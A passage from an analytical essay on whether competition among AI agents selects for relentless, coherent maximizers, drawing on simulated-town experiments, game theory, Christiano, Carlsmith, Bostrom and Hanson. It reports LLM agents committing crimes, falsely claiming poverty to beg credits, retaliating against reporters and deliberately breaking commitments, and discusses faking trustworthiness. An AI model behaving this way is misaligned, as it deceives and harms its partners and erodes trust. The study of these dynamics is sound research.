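All the agents survived in both the most peaceful town and the most criminal one. GPT-5-mini's agents barely broke the law, but they died because they neglected to maintain their energy supply. Grok's agents were all dead within four days. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, concluded from the logs that these deaths too were apparently due to lack of energy, rather than violence. They also found that crime gained the criminals nothing of value. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether agents benefit from crime.

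It is better evidence that agents' behavior depends on which other agents they live with. Crimes made up 4.6% of the actions of Grok's agents in the all-Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude's agents committed no crimes in the all-Claude town and a few in the mixed one. But they weren't especially honest. In the all-Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

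Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town with Grok agents and tested whether punishment deters crime. In one study, they made crime profitable and compared towns with and without penalties. One agent committed 90% of the crimes. Its profile, which came from the original experiment, included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning the agent treated reports against it as more conflict rather than as a drawback. In a later study, penalized agents that reoffended typically did so one simulated hour after the penalty. Criminals also retaliated against the agents that reported them.

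The other nine agents seem to have responded better to penalties than the main offender did. Over five runs, they committed 39 crimes when there were no penalties, 18 when the town punished some of the crimes that agents reported, and 9 when a signed record of every action could prove any report. These numbers are small, and victims reported few crimes, so the difference could be due to chance. But the decline fits the theory, in which retaliation deters only agents that care about the harm it does them. Blocking criminal actions in advance worked on every agent, including the main offender.

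### Binding oneself

A maximizer that looks far enough ahead can solve the seller's problem by posting a bond that the buyer receives if the dataset doesn't arrive. With a $40 bond, the seller earns $50 − $40 = $10 by taking the money and delivering nothing, and $30 by delivering. Any bond above $20 makes delivering more profitable. The seller still cares only about money, so markets with good contracts put little pressure on agents to value honesty for its own sake.

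Software agents may also be able to establish trust by reading each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which players submit programs that can read each other. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise, the programs will cooperate even if they meet only once, and neither player can gain by switching to a different program. But nobody can yet read a large neural network's intentions from its weights. Ao and Wu (2026) point out in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that an emerging standard already has agents publish a card with their provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how they will behave.

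Ao and Wu also answer Hendrycks's argument that an agent without scruples does better because it has more options. A visible constraint removes options but also changes how others respond. In their model, people choose between an AI that can't defect and one that can, and everyone sees the choice. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but defect if they expect the other side to.

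Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, and the extra satisfaction is worth 3. Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. If they can adopt the constrained AI, some will do so once conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population, because other conditional cooperators respond to the AI by cooperating.

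This success undermines itself because selfish people gain more from it than conditional cooperators do. If 40% of people are conditional cooperators, everyone earns 1 without AI. With it, conditional cooperators earn about 1.3 on average and selfish people about 2.1, because selfish people can safely defect against an AI that can't defect back. Selfish preferences therefore spread until nobody wants the constrained AI. The outcome can be better if people are free to refuse a deal. Everyone may then choose the constrained AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't, in which case both types earn the same. For a constraint to survive competition, people may therefore need to be able to refuse deals.

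In this model, selection acts on the preferences of people, who use AI as a tool. The same logic could apply to AI lineages, where an agent that can't cheat would attract both honest partners and thieves.

### Faking trustworthiness and outgrowing partners

A maximizer can also build a good reputation instead of posting a bond. Suppose a record of honesty adds $2 to the profit on each of an agent's next 50 deals. If one theft would ruin that record, the agent will steal only when it can take more than $100. Until it gets such a chance, it has the same record as an agent that would never steal, so competition can't select for one over the other.

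Language models already behave very differently under different incentives. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that every model tested broke almost none of its commitments in some games and almost all of them in others. In the games where models broke the most commitments, they had planned to do so more than 90% of the time. A model's good record in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

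Breaking commitments didn't reliably lead to higher payoffs, though. In one game, a group of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their commitments and a group of GPT agents broke 96.7%. The Llama agents earned 2.99 each because they still cooperated, while the GPT agents earned 2.00.

Large differences in power further weaken the case for trustworthiness. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliation works because it cuts the offender's payoff from 3 to 1 per round. A powerful agent might still earn 2.8 per round after its partner stopped cooperating. It would then gain from cooperating only if the chance of another round were at least 91%. If it could earn more than 3 without the partner, retaliation would not deter it.

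In the Diplomacy games, models rated their relationships with the other powers as steadily worse as they gained territory, with Claude Opus 4 the only exception. This could mean that models stop valuing partners they no longer need. But a growing power has usually taken land from its neighbors, who then have good reason to ally against it, so the models may have judged those relationships accurately.

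## Whether competition also selects what agents want

An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to run animal shelters will probably both begin by getting more money and computers. Competition will favor one goal over the other only if the goals affect how well the AIs do this. In that case, competition will change what agents want as well as how they pursue it.

The argument from competition has a problem whether or not an agent's goals affect how well it competes. If they don't, an agent with several values should be able to keep up with its rivals, and competition doesn't push the population toward coherent maximizers. If some goals do make an agent less competitive, proving theorems may be one of them. A single-minded theorem-prover might then outcompete agents with several values but lose to agents that want growth for its own sake.

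The argument survives in its original form only if copying a rival's strategy takes something that coherent maximizers have and pluralistic agents lack.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The idea of stealing a strategy comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

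*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies similar reasoning to AI. It assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has a strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can later use for whatever they want. If so, people who start with 90% of the world's resources and have AI they can trust would end up with about 90% of the influence. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. Wei Dai suggested that it works better as a goal, since researchers could try to make it true.

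The assumption is more plausible than it may sound, because an agent can put off spending on what it values. Suppose one agent reinvests everything and its wealth grows by 10% a period, while another spends about 0.9% of its wealth each period on animal shelters and its wealth grows by 9%. If they start equally rich, the first is 2.5 times as rich after 100 periods and about 9,000 times as rich after 1,000.

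But the second agent could copy the first agent and build its shelters later. Starting with $1 million, it would have $13.8 billion after 100 periods. If it built shelters along the way instead, it would have spent $614 million on them and have $5.5 billion left. Waiting therefore serves its goal better, unless it cares about animals that need shelter now.

An agent that waits has to remember what it was saving for, but this is a very small burden. A spacecraft that builds copies of itself already needs a huge store of data for navigation and manufacturing. A few more pages could hold instructions for what its descendants should do when they run out of new places to settle. If those pages slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be five light-years behind after traveling five billion light-years, a little more than the distance from the sun to the nearest other star. The gap can't grow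 forever, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

### Foresight and restraint

To copy a growth strategy, an agent needs the foresight to see that small expenses compound and the restraint to pass up things it wants now. An agent with contextual values may well lack the restraint. Seeing a hungry dog activates its concern for dogs, but thinking about what the money to feed it could become in 100 periods may not activate any of its values.

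It may not need much of either ability, though. If the shelter-builder notices the gap after ten periods and stops spending, its rival stays about 10% ahead, compared with 58% if it takes 50 periods to notice. Such a change can serve all of an agent's values, since a larger fortune later helps with each of them. The agent doesn't have to decide yet how to divide the money among them. The dog-shard and the diamond-shard both gained in much the same way when the daydreams ended.

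Wei Dai raised a harder problem in a comment on Christiano's post. An AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences takes on the user's mistakes, and people often don't understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he meant preferences more like wanting to make money and stay in control of it than like wanting to start a car company. He added that the AI would learn from an even smarter one that knew as much as any rival about which resources are useful. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples had been much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. He suspected that Christiano was relying on both meanings, since narrow preferences make an AI safer while broad ones make it more competitive.

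The objection applies to any agent that cares only about its current task. The coding agent from earlier values passing tests, honesty and its user, none of which gives it much reason to build up reserves. It can match a rival's growth only if its owner does the long-term planning or if it comes to care how its values will fare later.

A coherent maximizer can have the same weakness. One that wants to prove as many theorems as possible this year will use up all its resources by December. To copy a growth strategy, an agent needs concern for the distant future and enough self-control to act on it. Maximizers may have these traits more often, but an agent with several values can have them too.

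### Goals that put an agent at a disadvantage

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguished the people who do a job from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work, but the parent's love for the children determines its purpose. Carlsmith expects human workers to lose to AI in nearly every job, but human values could still do well if capable AI served them. Even then, some goals might put an AI at a disadvantage, even if developers could give it any goals equally easily.

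The clearest example is an agent with what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose it arrives in a new galaxy and can travel 1% faster if it burns most of what it finds. It will do so at once, but the theorem-prover won't, because it wants the galaxy for computers. After five billion light-years, the theorem-prover is 50 million light-years behind, and the locust-like agent reaches everything in between first.

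Carlsmith lists several other ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Some agents will lie and steal when others won't. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which only some agents mind. Agents that care about people have to protect them, and people are fragile. Agents can save effort by not caring whether their successors share their values. Some values may be easier to persuade others to adopt. Agents that don't stop to reflect may get ahead even when they are mistaken by their own standards.

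An agent can lose a conflict just because fighting puts more of what it values at risk. Suppose two equally strong agents want the same territory. Either can start a war, which has a 30% chance of destroying the territory and otherwise gives the attacker control. If neither attacks, a coin toss decides who gets it. Both agents value their own control at 10, but the ruthless agent values its rival's control at 0, while the humane agent values it at 8 because people would survive under either.

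If the ruthless agent gets the chance, it will attack, since it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from attacking and only 5 from the coin toss. The humane agent moves first. It can attack and expect 7, wait for its rival to attack and expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, or surrender and get 8. So it surrenders, although it has the same weapons as its rival and understands its rival's strategy perfectly.

These handicaps affect different agents:

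| Possible handicap | Agent that cares about people | Theorem-prover | Locust-like agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to lie or steal | Yes | No | No |
| Minds the suffering a strategy causes | Yes | No | No |
| Has fragile people to protect | Yes | No | No |
| Has to check that successors share its goal | Yes | Yes | Less |
| Wants resources left over to use | Yes | Yes | No |

If scruples and sympathy handicap agents most, competition favors agents without side constraints, which supports the argument's claim about relentlessness. But scruples may be an advantage where agents can choose their partners, as they were for the seller known to keep its word. Checking successors and saving resources for later use hold back the theorem-prover as well. None of the handicaps in the table comes from having several goals, so they don't lead competition to favor unity.

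Checking successors' goals could be an especially large disadvantage when AI systems redesign themselves quickly. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. An agent that doesn't care what its successor wants can build one in ten months. The theorem-prover needs eleven, because it also tests whether its successor still wants to prove theorems. After 110 months, the careless lineage has doubled its capability eleven times and the careful one ten times, so the careless lineage is twice as capable.

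Competition of this kind would select against agents that insist on a fixed goal, such as the paperclip maximizer, a common example in writing on AI risk. It would favor agents that are happy to see any capable descendant flourish. But an agent that doesn't check its successors carefully also takes a risk, because a successor might turn on it or lose interest in growing. Even a lineage that cares only about growth would therefore probably benefit from some checking, and the best amount depends on how often redesigns go wrong.

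### What competition might leave behind

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how selection could eliminate things people value while life becomes ever more complex. In one scenario, brain emulations hire specialized software, perhaps an arithmetic module to do their accounts, then a language module to speak for them, and finally an executive module to run their lives. Emulations that keep doing these things themselves gradually lose to those that hire software. Eventually there could be a rich, sophisticated society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom doesn't predict this, but argues that past progress gives us little reason to rule it out.

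Humor and music might survive if they were useful as signals. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit because an unfit bird couldn't sustain one, and human displays may work similarly. Bostrom doubts that signaling will be enough to preserve them. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and software can reproduce without them. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, which may take fewer resources than watching it perform. And some displays, such as gang violence, aren't worth preserving.

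Bostrom distinguishes two ways to be outcompeted. An agent can lose its resources and die out, or it can keep growing while its share of the total shrinks. The shelter-builder that grows at 9% a period multiplies its wealth about 5,500 times over 100 periods, but its share of the two agents' combined wealth falls from 50% to 29%. It may be doing very well by its own standards, but Bostrom still considers this a disaster because the other agent uses resources that could have gone to something better, and may eventually take the rest by force.

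Competition could also lead agents to change their own goals. Suppose agents can inspect each other's goals and prefer partners that give the most weight to keeping agreements. An agent that gives 30% of the weight to keeping agreements and 70% to proving theorems will lose partners to one that gives keeping agreements 40%, and that agent will lose them to one that gives it 50%. If agents need partners to survive and can't agree to stop raising that weight, they will end up giving almost no weight to proving theorems. Agents that started out with very different goals could end up wanting nearly the same things.

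Competition selects what agents want only if they can see one another's goals, share the same technology, and live so close to ruin that a small disadvantage kills them. Even then, one set of goals may not be best for everyone. Suppose an aggressive agent takes 10 from a dispute with a passive one, which gets nothing. Two passive agents get 5 each, and two aggressive agents lose 5 each by fighting. The two types do equally well when half the population is aggressive, so neither replaces the other. Agents in a lasting alliance might also add parts of each other's goals to their own.

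A world of locust-like agents might not be completely bleak. Carlsmith notes that they would have to build spaceships and keep becoming more intelligent, and that consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself well. They might also cooperate, and their changing strategies could make their world more varied than a universe of paperclips. Carlsmith compares this world to nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying, but still thinks it could plausibly be very bad.

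### Races for unclaimed space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how selection would act on interstellar colonists. Colonists land at a star and use its resources to build more colony spacecraft. The first to arrive gets the star, because nobody enforces property rights at the frontier. If colonists differ in what they want and the process lasts long enough, those at the frontier will be descended from the colonists who moved fastest, whatever the first colonists intended.

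Selection also determines how many seeds survive. At the very front, on average only one seed from each colony lives to start another. If two survived, some colonists could fly faster, lose more seeds on the way, and still start a new colony, and their descendants would become the new front.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expects colonists at the front to spend little on luxuries and to ignore what happens to a star system after their seeds have left. This supports the idea that competition selects for growth-oriented behavior, if his assumptions hold. He gives at least a 5% chance that they apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

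Slower agents might still keep some resources. In the 1998 model, the colonists can leave large amounts of resources unused behind them. The 2008 chapter assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, though perhaps not against long-range weapons.

A race produces less selection when each trip is longer. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips and so go through many generations, while long-range settlement would involve few. Crossing five billion light-years takes 500 million generations if each trip covers ten light-years, but only five if each covers a billion. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel even a million light-years in one trip. If that is wrong, the first colonists' choices could matter much more than later selection.

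The speed of light also limits what locusts can gain by burning resources. No rival can fly more than about 1% faster than a ship that travels at 99% of light speed. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 3.5 times as much energy per ship. But even a 1% advantage can matter over long enough distances, as the 50-million-light-year gap shows.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defense has the advantage over attack in space. On this view, leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. Even if defense is easy, it protects only what an agent already holds, so locusts could still win the race to unclaimed galaxies, which could make the loss larger than 20%.

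### What could end the competition first

Selection is slow when the advantage is small, so binding agreements, enforced limits or the rise of one dominant power could each end competition before it changes agents' values much.

Agreements work best in races that everyone would rather avoid. Suppose two theorem-provers will each get 50 galaxies if they expand slowly, but only 20 if both burn resources for speed. If only one burns them, it gets 60 and the other gets 5. Each is tempted to race, but both would gain from a treaty they could enforce. Carlsmith is optimistic about solving many such problems, and thinks better technology may make promises easier to rely on. But locusts would gain nothing from a treaty to slow down, because they want to burn resources, so Carlsmith considers them a harder problem than ordinary arms races.

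Bostrom suggests that agents that spend resources on enjoyment could join a military alliance whose members permanently commit to it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motivations. If the alliance won, they would be safe from their own allies. They would do better to bargain early, while they have more to offer. In the earlier example, the shelter-builder has half of the two agents' wealth at the start but only 29% after 100 periods.

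A government could instead tax the fastest-growing agents. Suppose half of a country's wealth belongs to agents that grow at 10% a period and half to agents that grow at 9%. If the government takes about 0.45% of the faster agents' wealth each period and gives it to the slower ones, both groups grow at 9.5% and keep equal shares, so selection between them stops. But selection continues among countries, because a neighboring country that starts equally rich and grows at 10% will be 58% richer after 100 periods.

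Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution permanently. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance. Without outside rivals, it could subsidize activities that competition would otherwise eliminate. It could also ban the most dangerous kinds of agents, but Bostrom doubts that a ban would be enough. Some people would already give up leisure to multiply faster, and new kinds of agents could emerge as minds learn and combine. Preventing this completely might require a society in which nobody is allowed to experiment or change.

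The chance to impose limits on space colonists may not last. Hanson points out that while the region near Earth is growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once progress slows, pursuers are no faster than the ships they are chasing and can't catch them. Colonists who are far enough away can then compete without interference.

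Carlsmith warns that limits strict enough to stop locusts could themselves be frightening, since they might restrict reproduction, technology, space travel and the creation of new kinds of minds. People may support such controls because they imagine an ideal version, but get tyranny, incompetence or permanent stagnation instead. Bostrom argues that a singleton could interfere very little and allow experiments, because it could step in later if one became dangerous. But it would have to keep that ability, and factions within it could start competing for control.

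Carlsmith still thinks that the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like agents. The case for accepting the risks of such limits depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. If unchecked locusts would reduce the future's value by 20%, as the commenter estimated, limits that stopped them would be worthwhile only if the limits had less than a 20% chance of destroying all of that value. If attackers have the advantage and locusts would take nearly everything, much riskier limits could be justified.
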